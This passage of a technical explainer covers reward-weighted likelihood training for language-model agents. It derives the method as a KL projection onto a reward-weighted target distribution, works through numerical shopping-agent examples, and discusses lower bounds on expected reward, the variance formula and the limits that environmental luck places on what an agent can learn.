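# Reward-weighted likelihood training of language-model agents

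## Agents, trajectories and learning by imitation

Reward-weighted likelihood training is a method for improving language-model agents with their own experience. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with an outside system, called the environment. The model writes a command, the environment executes it and returns some text, and the model writes again. Developers let the agent attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce its own attempts, giving more weight to those with higher scores. This fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, the same computation that teaches a model to imitate human text. The method shares the goal of reinforcement learning, which is to achieve higher scores through trial and error. The mathematics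 connecting supervised learning and reinforcement learning in this way dates from the 1990s.

### One attempt at a task

WebShop is a simulated shopping site where researchers test agents. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows two attempts at one WebShop task, which is to buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars.

In the first attempt, an agent that learned only from demonstrations writes a plan to search for the product. It issues the command `search[hair growth treatment 3pc]`, and the site returns a page of results. The agent then writes that a three-piece set at 15.99 dollars fits the request, clicks on it, and receives the product details. It reasons that the set already has three pieces, so there is no option to choose, and clicks "buy now". WebShop scores a purchase by how well its attributes and price match the request, and this one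 earns 0.5 out of 1 because the agent never selected the colour option. In the second attempt, an agent that also trained on comparisons between failed and successful attempts runs the same search and picks the same product, but it clicks the "3pcs" option before buying and earns 1.0.

The pattern of reasoning, command and reply comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. A piece of reasoning is a *thought*, a command is an *action*, and the environment's reply is an *observation*. Thoughts have no effect on the environment. They matter only because the model reads them back when it writes what comes next. One thought and action followed by one observation make a *turn*, and the full record of an attempt is a *trajectory*. With h for thoughts, a for actions and o for observations, the first attempt is

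$$\tau = (h_1, a_1, o_1, h_2, a_2, o_2, h_3, a_3).$$

The purchase ends the episode, so the last turn has no observation. A turn can hold a lot of text, which the notation doesn't show. The thought before the failed purchase alone is 55 words long. Other environments need more turns. The demonstrations that Song and colleagues used averaged 4.9 turns for WebShop, 10.1 for ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) and 14.4 for ScienceWorld (simulated school experiments).

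### Whose tokens the loss covers

The *policy*, written π, is the probability distribution over the agent's next output given the history so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. But the model writes only part of a trajectory, so the probability of the whole record has factors from two sources:

$$p_\pi(\tau \mid u) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(h_t, a_t \mid u, c_{t-1}) \; \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_t \mid u, c_{t-1}, a_t).$$

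Here u is the task instruction, cₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before turn t, and T is the number of turns. The first product is the agent's contribution and the second is the environment's, where P is the probability that the shop returns this page after this click. Furmston and Barber (2012), in *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems*, split the probability of a path this way for decision problems in general. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, write only the agent's factors, which is correct because they assume a deterministic environment, where every P equals 1.

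Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and those parameters appear only in the agent's sum. The environment's sum is a constant as far as training goes, and its gradient is zero. A developer can therefore train an agent on WebShop without knowing anything about how the site ranks its search results. From here on, π(τ) means the agent's factors alone. Written out over tokens, with x for the whole text of the trajectory,

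$$\log \pi(\tau) = \sum_k m_k \log \pi(x_k \mid x_{<k}),$$

where m is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for tokens of the instruction and the observations. This string of ones and zeros is the *loss mask*. Masked tokens stay in the model's input, so the agent still reads the search results before it chooses a product. The training just never asks the model to predict them.

Without the mask, a successful purchase would train the model to reproduce the shop's pages as if it had chosen their contents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats omitting the mask as a serious, silent error. It recommends building the mask segment by segment while recording the trajectory, and adding a check that halts training if no agent tokens are left. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025) also leaves observations out of the main loss by default,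 because it regards them as feedback rather than part of the model's behaviour, but it allows an extra loss term for them.

Recent experiments suggest that the extra term can help. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared terminal agents given supervised fine-tuning on actions alone with agents fine-tuned on both actions and observations, then trained both with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on actions alone left the model worse than the base model at predicting the terminal's output. After reinforcement learning, the agents that had also learned to predict observations performed better and kept more variety in the later parts of their commands, where flags and file paths usually appear. The paper's explanation, that action-only training destroys a useful ability to predict consequences, is plausible but tentative.

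Observations are hard to predict because much of their content is noise. A product code on a shopping page is almost unguessable, yet the usual loss, −log p for a token of probability p, pushes the model hard to predict such tokens. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) instead uses 1 − p in a separate loss for observations. This multiplies each token's gradient by p, so a token that the model gave a 1% chance contributes a hundredth of the gradient it would under the usual loss. Predicting observations is a second objective that developers may add. In the reward-weighted objective itself, the observation terms drop out algebraically, and observation tokens stay masked.

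### Reward, cloning and KL divergence

The score of a trajectory is its *reward*, r(τ), which in these environments lies between 0 and 1. The *expected reward* of a policy is the average score of the trajectories it produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,r(\tau)\,].$$

The purpose of the training is to raise J. ALFWorld gives a reward of only 0 or 1, so the expected reward on a task is the *pass rate*, the probability that the agent succeeds. WebShop gives partial credit, so expected reward and pass rate can differ widely. An agent that Song and colleagues trained on demonstrations averaged 63.1 points out of 100 on WebShop but completed 33% of the tasks perfectly.

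That agent learned by *behavioural cloning*, supervised training that maximises the likelihood of demonstrated trajectories. The objective is the average of log π(τ) over a set D of demonstrations. The demonstrations may come from people, search programs or a stronger model. For WebShop, Song and colleagues combined a few human examples with GPT-4 attempts that had scored above 0.7. The reward of a demonstration in the set does not affect the objective, so a purchase that scored 0.75 has the same weight as a perfect one.

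To say what likelihood training does to a policy, one needs a measure of the distance between probability distributions. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) from q to π is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because the average is over outcomes drawn from the distribution written first. Suppose a task can be completed in two ways, A and B, and q uses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The table compares two imperfect copies of q, using natural logarithms.

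| Policy π | π(A) | π(B) | KL(q‖π) | KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly abandons B | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| Overuses B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.226 | 0.311 |

The two divergences rank the copies in opposite orders. KL(q‖π) heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to something q does one time in ten, and it grows without limit as π(B) approaches zero. KL(π‖q) penalises the same omission only slightly, levelling off at about 0.105, but it also penalises a policy for often doing what q does rarely.

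Maximising likelihood minimises the KL divergence with the data's distribution as the first argument, because the only term containing π is minus the average of log π over the data. This training pushes the model to keep some probability on everything in its data, including the demonstrators' mistakes.

### The training objective and its origins

Reward-weighted likelihood makes two changes to behavioural cloning. The trajectories come from the agent itself, and each one carries its reward as a weight. If N trajectories come from a *sampling policy* π_old, which stays fixed while the new policy trains, the objective is to maximise

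$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_i) \log \pi(\tau_i), \qquad \tau_i \sim \pi_{\text{old}}.$$

Training on this objective makes the sampled attempts more likely, weighting each in proportion to its reward. An attempt with reward 0 contributes nothing to the sum. When all rewards are 0 or 1, the method imitates the successes and drops the rest, which is called *filtered behavioural cloning* or *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*.

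The WebShop task illustrates the effect. Suppose that an agent on the product page buys at once half the time, for a reward of 0.5, and selects the option first the other half, for a reward of 1, so its expected reward is 0.75. The two choices enter the objective with weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The policy that best fits these weights buys at once with probability 1/3 and selects the option first with probability 2/3, which raises the expected reward to about 0.83. Buying at once becomes less likely because probabilities must sum to one and the better choice has the larger weight. The objective does not penalize buying at once, and even trains the agent to imitate it to some extent. The weight also applies to the whole trajectory, including any mistakes. In the attempt that scored 1.0, one thought misstates the price limit as 50 dollars, and training on that attempt would reinforce this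 error along with the correct click.

The idea predates language models. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) analysed the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. Most methods of the time followed the gradient of the expected reward in small steps. Dayan and Hinton proved that under certain conditions their rule must increase the average reward even when it changes the parameters by a large amount. The proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to the estimates.

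*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) extended the approach to robot arms and named it reward-weighted regression. Its policies added Gaussian noise to a linear prediction of the motor command, so maximising the weighted likelihood was equivalent to weighted least-squares regression. A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of training. Each command received its reward immediately, so the method did not have to deal with long trajectories. The term now refers to the general loop of sampling a batch of trajectories with the current policy, fitting a new policy to them by weighted likelihood, and repeating, as described in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021).

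The loop reached language models by a different route. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out reasoning for many questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, nearly matching a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Expert iteration, a technique in which a learner imitates a slower and stronger version of itself, inspired the method, which they presented as an approximation to policy-gradient training. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation. A learned reward model scored the translations, and each round of fine-tuning used a stricter cut-off than the last. On a German–English benchmark, the average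 reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 with one batch of samples and to 83.1 after a second.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) traces these methods back to Dayan and Hinton. Its version, ReST-EM, applies the reward-weighted objective above to competition mathematics and programming problems, with rewards of 0 or 1. The models improved more from their own filtered solutions than from human-written ones, although the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. According to Singh and colleagues, ReST-EM differs from standard reinforcement learning because it samples once per round from a fixed policy, while standard methods keep sampling from the policy as it changes.

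An agent's trajectory mixes the model's own text with replies from its environment, unlike a solution to a mathematics problem, which the model writes without interruption. In 2022, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 3,000 successful question-answering trajectories, training them to generate the environment's replies too. *ReST meets ReAct* turned this into a loop, and after two rounds a small model with about a hundredth of the parameters performed comparably to the large model the loop had started from. In 2024, Xi and colleagues applied the reward-weighted objective to whole trajectories across shopping, household and other environments, in a method called AgentEvol.

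Behavioural cloning works when the demonstrator is better than the learner, because the learner copies better behaviour than its own. In reward-weighted training, the demonstrator and the learner are the same model, and the scores are the only new information. If every attempt earned the same score, the weights would all be equal, and the policy that best fitted the data would be the one that produced it. Why, then, should a policy improve by imitating its own better attempts, and when does it not?

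## Why reward-weighted likelihood is a KL projection onto a better policy

A policy can improve by imitating its own attempts because the reward weights change the distribution it imitates. The model fits π_old with each trajectory's probability multiplied by its reward and the result normalized. This distribution has a higher expected reward than π_old whenever the rewards vary, and maximum likelihood moves the model towards it.

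### The target distribution

Let p_old(τ) be the probability of a whole trajectory under the sampling policy, including the environment's factors. The *target distribution* is

$$q(\tau) = \frac{r(\tau)\, p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Dividing by J(π_old) makes the probabilities sum to one, because the sum of r(τ)p_old(τ) over all trajectories is, by definition, the expected reward J(π_old). In a deterministic environment, p_old(τ) equals π_old(τ), so q(τ) = r(τ)π_old(τ)/J(π_old).

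Suppose a shopping agent has three possible trajectories on one task. In trajectory A, it finds the right product, selects the right option and buys it, earning a reward of 1. In B, it buys the right product with the wrong option and earns 0.5. In C, it gives up and earns 0.

| Trajectory | Reward | Probability under π_old | Reward × probability | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
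| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The old policy's expected reward is 0.25. Under q it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Rearranging the definition gives q(τ)/p_old(τ) = r(τ)/J(π_old), so a trajectory gains probability if its reward is above the old policy's average and loses probability if it is below. B's reward is only 0.5, but its probability doubles because the average is 0.25. If the average were 0.7, B would lose probability. The increase in average reward from p_old to q depends on how much the rewards vary.

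The formula requires nonnegative rewards and an agent that succeeds at least sometimes. If it never succeeds, J(π_old) is zero and q does not exist. For negative rewards, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) splits the objective into a divergence from the reward-weighted good trajectories, which training reduces, and a divergence from the bad trajectories, which training increases. The second divergence can grow without limit, so the problem is no longer a projection.

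### From KL divergence to weighted likelihood

A developer cannot simply install q in a neural network. Training has to search the policies that the network can represent for the one closest to q, and this search is the *projection*. Distance here means KL divergence with q as the first argument:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\pi) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log q(\tau) \;-\; \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log p_\pi(\tau).$$

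The first sum does not contain π. Substituting the definition of q into the second turns it into an average over trajectories from the sampling policy:

$$\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log p_\pi(\tau) = \frac{1}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,r(\tau)\log p_\pi(\tau)\,\big].$$

As in behavioural cloning, the environment's part of log p_π(τ) is a constant, which leaves only the agent's part, log π(τ):

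$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\pi) = -\frac{1}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,r(\tau)\log \pi(\tau)\,\big] + \text{constant}.$$

J(π_old) is a fixed positive number once π_old has produced its samples, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the reward-weighted likelihood. The average over N sampled trajectories estimates the expectation. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cancellation for agents that ask clarifying questions, with the user as the environment.

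In the shopping example, the objective is 0.10 log π(A) + 0.15 log π(B), which is largest when π(A) = 0.4 and π(B) = 0.6. C has a reward of 0, so it drops out of the objective and gets probability 0.

The reverse divergence, KL(p_π‖q), can't be estimated this way because it is an average over trajectories from the new policy, which nobody has collected yet. In the example, it is also infinite at the start, because π_old produces C 60% of the time and q never does. KL(q‖p_π) starts at 0.97 and falls to zero when the model matches q.

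A network may be unable to match q. Suppose this one cannot tell A and B apart, so B is always three times as likely as A. The closest policy it can represent has probabilities 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with an expected reward of 0.625. The projection loses some of the gain, but the policy is still much better than π_old.

### The target as a series of choices

An agent picks its trajectory one action at a time, and q can be split in the same way. Let V(h) be the expected final reward of π_old after a history h, and Q(h, a) its expected final reward after it then takes action a. The probability of that action under q is

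$$q(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\; \frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

An action becomes more likely if it raises the expected reward. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the case where rewards are 0 or 1. The formula is then Bayes' rule, and q(a|h) is the probability that the agent took action a, given h and that it later succeeded.

Suppose A and B both start by opening the right product page, while C does not. The old policy opens the page with probability 0.4, and its expected reward from there is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. This is 2.5 times the overall expected reward of 0.25, so the probability of opening the page rises by the same factor under q, from 0.4 to 1. Once on the page, the old policy selects the right option with probability 0.25. That option leads to a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.625 from the page, so its probability rises to 0.25 × 1/0.625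 = 0.4. The probability of A under q is therefore 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Training this way doesn't require calculating Q or V. The weighted sample already reflects them, because actions that tend to lead to high rewards get more total weight. In a random environment, lucky replies from the environment also get more weight, although the agent cannot reproduce them.

### Two lower bounds on the expected reward

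The projection argument identifies the destination. It does not yet show that a model which stops halfway, or cannot reach q, has improved. Two lower bounds on expected reward fill this gap, and both depend on the same quantity:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\log \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\pi).$$

G measures how much closer the new policy is to q than the old one was. It is zero at π_old and increases with the reward-weighted likelihood. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio.

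**The Jensen bound.** Xi and colleagues derive AgentEvol from expectation-maximisation. They treat the reward as proportional to the probability of an imagined success event, so the log-probability of success is log J(π) up to a constant. For any distribution s over trajectories,

$$\log J(\pi) = \log \sum_\tau s(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)}{s(\tau)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim s}[\log r(\tau)] - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,p_\pi).$$

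This step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Furmston and Barber get the same bound from the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the gap between the two sides equals the KL divergence from s to the policy's reward-weighted distribution.

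Expectation-maximisation raises the bound in two alternating steps. The expectation step keeps the policy at π_old and chooses s to close the gap, which gives s = q. The maximisation step keeps s at q and chooses π. Only the term −KL(q‖p_π) depends on π, so this step is the projection. With s = q, the bound simplifies to

$$\log J(\pi) \ge \log J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + G(\pi).$$

**The tangent bound.** Mukherjee and colleagues work with J itself. Write u(τ) for the ratio p_π(τ)/p_old(τ). The expected reward of the new policy is then the average of r(τ)u(τ) over the old policy's trajectories, provided that the new policy produces nothing the old one never would. For every positive number u, it is true that u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Rewards are not negative, so multiplying by them preserves the inequality:

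$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,r(\tau)\,u(\tau)\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,r(\tau)\,(1+\log u(\tau))\,\big] = J(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\big(1+G(\pi)\big).$$

At π_old every ratio is 1 and G is zero, so the bound equals J. Since expected reward is never below the bound, a new policy that raises the bound has a higher expected reward than π_old. The Jensen bound also equals J at π_old and gives the same guarantee. Any policy closer to q than π_old was therefore has a higher expected reward, even if it doesn't fit q fully. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses a bound of this kind to explain why ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data works.

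Taking exponentials in the Jensen bound gives J(π) ≥ J(π_old)e^G. Because e^G ≥ 1 + G, the Jensen bound is at least as tight as the tangent bound on a single task. The table compares the two bounds for five policies in the shopping example.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | G | Tangent bound | Jensen bound | True J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_old | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
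| After a small step towards q | 0.114, 0.341, 0.545 | 0.129 | 0.282 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Cannot tell A and B apart | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.916 | 0.479 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Equal to q | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.970 | 0.493 | 0.660 | 0.700 |
| Almost always A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −1.128 | −0.032 | 0.081 | 0.985 |

The last policy has by far the highest expected reward, but both bounds are lower for it than for π_old because it gives almost no probability to B, which makes up 60% of q. A higher bound guarantees a higher expected reward, but expected reward can also rise when the bound falls, since the bounds can be very loose far from π_old. The guarantee also assumes exact averages, and a developer with a few sampled trajectories can only estimate G.

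The choice of bound matters more when an agent trains on many tasks. Suppose an agent passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with equal numbers of attempts at each. Averaging the tangent bound over the tasks weights each trajectory by its plain reward, so the easy task gets 90% of the total weight. Averaging the Jensen bound divides each reward by the expected reward on its own task, which gives both tasks equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this choice in terms of pass rates, where the gradient of the log pass rate is the gradient of the pass rate divided by the pass rate. In code, switching from the tangent bound to the Jensen bound means dividing by the number of successes on a task instead of the number of attempts.

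Xi and colleagues define a separate q for each task, but only up to a constant of proportionality. This constant differs between tasks, and their final objective omits it. The objective still bounds the average reward over tasks, so the guarantee still holds. But it does not bound the average of the log rewards, and it gives more weight to tasks that the agent already does well.

### One gradient step or a full refit

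At π_old, the tangent bound has the same slope as the expected reward. The identity ∇ log p = ∇p/p gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,r(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\,]\,\Big|_{\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}} = \sum_\tau r(\tau)\,\nabla p_\pi(\tau)\,\Big|_{\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}} = \nabla J(\pi)\,\Big|_{\pi=\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

The right-hand side is the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small parameter change raises the expected reward fastest. The gradient of KL(q‖p_π) at the same point is this vector divided by −J(π_old). REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples trajectories, takes one step along an estimate of the policy gradient, and samples again. The first small step of reward-weighted training is therefore a REINFORCE step.

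From the second step on, REINFORCE recalculates q for its current policy, whereas reward-weighted training keeps the old q. Furmston and Barber point out that this is the only difference between policy gradients and expectation-maximisation in how they use the reward-weighted distribution.

*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) describes both methods as alternating between two operations. An *improvement operator* turns a policy into a better distribution, here q, and a *projection operator* finds the closest policy to q that the model can represent. REINFORCE takes a single gradient step of the projection before it improves the target again. A full refit completes the projection, so it corresponds to an expectation-maximisation step.

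*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the two extremes with S, the number of gradient steps taken between rounds of sampling from the policy. For an agent that makes a single choice and has one adjustable score per option, the paper shows that the gradient with respect to each score is J(π_old) times the difference between the option's probability under q and its current probability. In the shopping example, the gradients start at 0.075 for A, 0.075 for B and −0.15 for C. A step of size 1 gives the second policy in the table above, with an expected reward of 0.284.

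A full refit keeps fitting the same q until B has a probability of 0.6. REINFORCE's gradient for B, however, is π(B)(0.5 − J(π)). Once the expected reward J(π) passes 0.5, this gradient becomes negative and REINFORCE pushes B down, because B's reward of 0.5 is now below average.

The REINFORCE route can be much slower. Wang and colleagues simulated choices in which the best option had a reward of 1, the second best 0.7 and the others 0.3, and the best option started with a probability of 1% or less. REINFORCE with exact gradients quickly moved to the second-best option and stayed near it for a long time. With 512 steps per round, training progressed steadily to the best option. A step in the direction of steepest local improvement can lower the probability of a rare but excellent choice, whereas q always multiplies the best choice's probability by the largest factor. These results are for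 single choices and exact averages, so they show what can happen, not what a language-model agent will do.

Other reinforcement learning algorithms use different improvement operators. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) lists several, shown below before normalisation. A is the advantage, Q(h, a) − V(h), and β is a positive constant that controls how strongly the target favours good actions.

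| Method | Improved probability of action a |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | π_old(a) Q(a) |
| Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) | π_old(a) exp(Q(a)/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | π_old(a) exp(A(a)/β) |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | exp(Q(a)/β) |

According to Ghosh and colleagues, PPO also reverses the arguments of the KL divergence. The reversed form concentrates probability on the action that looks best and can quickly make a policy almost deterministic. They see this as the reason PPO needs to limit its updates.

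A target policy with higher expected reward does not always produce a better trained policy, because the projection can undo the gain. Ghosh and colleagues tested targets based on powers of the expected reward in a small four-room maze. With the usual KL projection, these targets sped up early learning but led to a suboptimal final policy. Plain rewards avoid this problem because the gradient of J is zero at the best policy the model can represent. The gradient of the projection is therefore also zero there, so training does not move the policy away.

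de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, apply improvement followed by projection to language-model agents. Their method draws small random batches from a store of recent trajectories, keeps the best few of each batch by rank, and trains the model to imitate them. It matched PPO and GRPO, another policy-gradient method, on the puzzle game Sokoban and on published results for question answering with a search engine. It did so without a second network to estimate values or repeated attempts from the same starting state.

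### Better than the old policy, but not usually optimal

Xi and colleagues call q an estimate of the "optimal policy". In the shopping example, the optimal policy always chooses A and earns a reward of 1, while q chooses A only 40% of the time and earns 0.70 on average.

With the policy held at π_old, q maximises the Jensen bound, which equals the average log reward minus the KL divergence from π_old. In the example, q scores log 0.25, or −1.39, while a distribution that always chose A would score −2.30, because its better reward does not make up for its distance from π_old. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) proves a related result, that supervised training with exponential weights is a projection onto the optimum of a problem that also penalises distance from the starting policy. In both cases, "optimal" refers to the best trade-off between reward and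 distance from the starting policy, not to the expected reward alone.

The exception is when rewards are only 0 or 1 and the environment is deterministic. Then q contains only successes, so its expected reward is 1 and no policy can do better. AgentEvol's experiments come close to this case, because Xi and colleagues assume deterministic environments and count every partial score as zero. Even there, q is optimal only as a target. A network trained on one attempt per task does not reproduce q exactly, and their agents kept improving over several rounds.

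The exception does not hold when outcomes are random. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that picks each machine half the time succeeds at a rate of 0.5. After one exact update on its successes, it picks the better machine with probability 0.505 and succeeds at a rate of 0.50005. This closes 1% of the gap to the best policy, which always picks the better machine. Russo contrasts this result with an informal 2021 claim that the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from a desired score, "simply outputs the optimal actions".

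Getting further takes repetition. In the shopping example, each exact update multiplies every trajectory's probability by its reward again and then normalises.

| Exact updates | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.957 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.999 |

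The first update eliminates the failures and accounts for most of the gain. Each later update only halves the odds of the mediocre trajectory B against the good trajectory A. B's probability rises in the first update and then falls, because a reward of 0.5 is above average for the original agent and below average for every later one.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that repeated imitation of successes converges to an optimal policy for a broad class of decision problems, including ones with randomness. The result applies only to actions that the initial policy sometimes takes. If the shop had a fourth trajectory, D, that also earned a reward of 1 but had zero probability under the original policy, D would still have zero probability after any number of exact updates.

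## How large the improvement is and when it is guaranteed

When rewards vary, the target distribution q is better than the old policy. But a real policy gains only from the variation that comes from the agent's own choices, because no policy can reproduce luck in the environment's replies.

### The variance formula

Under q, a trajectory has probability r(τ)p_old(τ)/J(π_old). Averaging the reward over q therefore squares it:

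$$J(q) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,r(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[\,r(\tau)^2\,]}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})} = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

The last step holds because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Ghosh and colleagues prove this formula and note that the gain can be arbitrarily small. In the shopping example, the rewards have a variance of 0.1125, so the gain is 0.1125/0.25 = 0.45, which is the rise from 0.25 to 0.70.

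If every trajectory earns the same reward, the variance is zero, so an agent that always passes a task learns nothing new from its successes. In a deterministic environment, learning also stalls for a policy that makes nearly the same choices every time, even a poor one, because its rewards hardly vary. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a reason to add a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the policy's choices.

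The variance in reward must come from different attempts at the same task. If an agent always passes one task and always fails another, its rewards vary across the batch, but it can't use this variance to improve because it doesn't choose its tasks.

### Luck in a random environment

Suppose an agent needs a document and can request it from a main server, which responds 60% of the time, or from a mirror, which responds 30% of the time. It makes one request and chooses each server equally often, so its pass rate is 0.45. The table shows the four possible trajectories. The last column is for the policy that matches q as closely as possible.

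| Trajectory | Old policy | Target q | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main server, success | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Main server, failure | 0.20 | 0 | 0.267 |
| Mirror, success | 0.15 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Mirror, failure | 0.35 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Pass rate | 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 |

Every trajectory in q succeeds, but the agent controls only the choice of server. The main server accounts for 0.30/0.45 = 2/3 of the successes, so a policy that copies the choices in q requests the document from the main server two thirds of the time. That server still fails to respond to 40% of those requests. The new pass rate is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.50.

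The target gains 0.55 but the policy gains only 0.05, because the rest of the target's gain comes from luck. The reward variance is 0.2475. Of this, 0.0225 comes from the difference between the two servers' success rates and 0.225 from the randomness of each server. Dividing each part by the old pass rate of 0.45 gives 0.05 for the agent's choice and 0.50 for luck.

A larger network would not help because, as Ghosh and colleagues note, even a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every situation sometimes cannot reach q. Russo writes that a policy trained on successes imitates their actions but "cannot re-create the luck".

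Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, state when this problem arises for agents that predict their actions from a desired outcome. With unlimited data, such an agent reliably achieves the outcome if and only if knowing the outcome does not change the probabilities of the environment's replies. The server example violates this condition because the main server responds to 60% of requests in reality but 100% in the successful trajectories.

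Luck can make a policy choose badly if the rule for selecting trajectories differs from the true objective. Paster and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses equally often among three actions. One always earns 1, and another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but −2.5 on average. If a developer keeps only the attempts that earned exactly 1, a third of them are gambles. A policy cloned from these attempts earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has, because filtering removed the gamble's losses. Using nonnegative rewards directly as weights prevents this, because the total weight of an action's attempts is then proportional to its average reward.

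One remedy is to group trajectories so that the group reflects what the agent did but not how the environment happened to respond, and then label each trajectory with its group's average return. On Connect Four against a random opponent, where the best possible score is 1, an agent trained this way scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for one trained on raw returns. On the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

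This kind of luck affects agents when a website returns different results on different days or a simulated user answers unpredictably. It does not affect a language model writing a solution to a mathematics problem, because the text it writes is the only thing that changes. Hidden information also introduces luck. For example, an agent that finds a mug in the first drawer it opens was lucky if nothing in the task pointed to that drawer. A little randomness does not necessarily ruin the result. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves, for related methods that predict actions from a goal, that policies and their values do not change abruptly when a deterministic environment becomes slightly random.

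### The update that a policy can make

Let a *state* s be everything that the policy takes into account when it chooses an action. For a language-model agent, this is the history so far, so Q(s, a) and V(s) mean the same as before, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions. Grouping the reward-weighted likelihood by state gives

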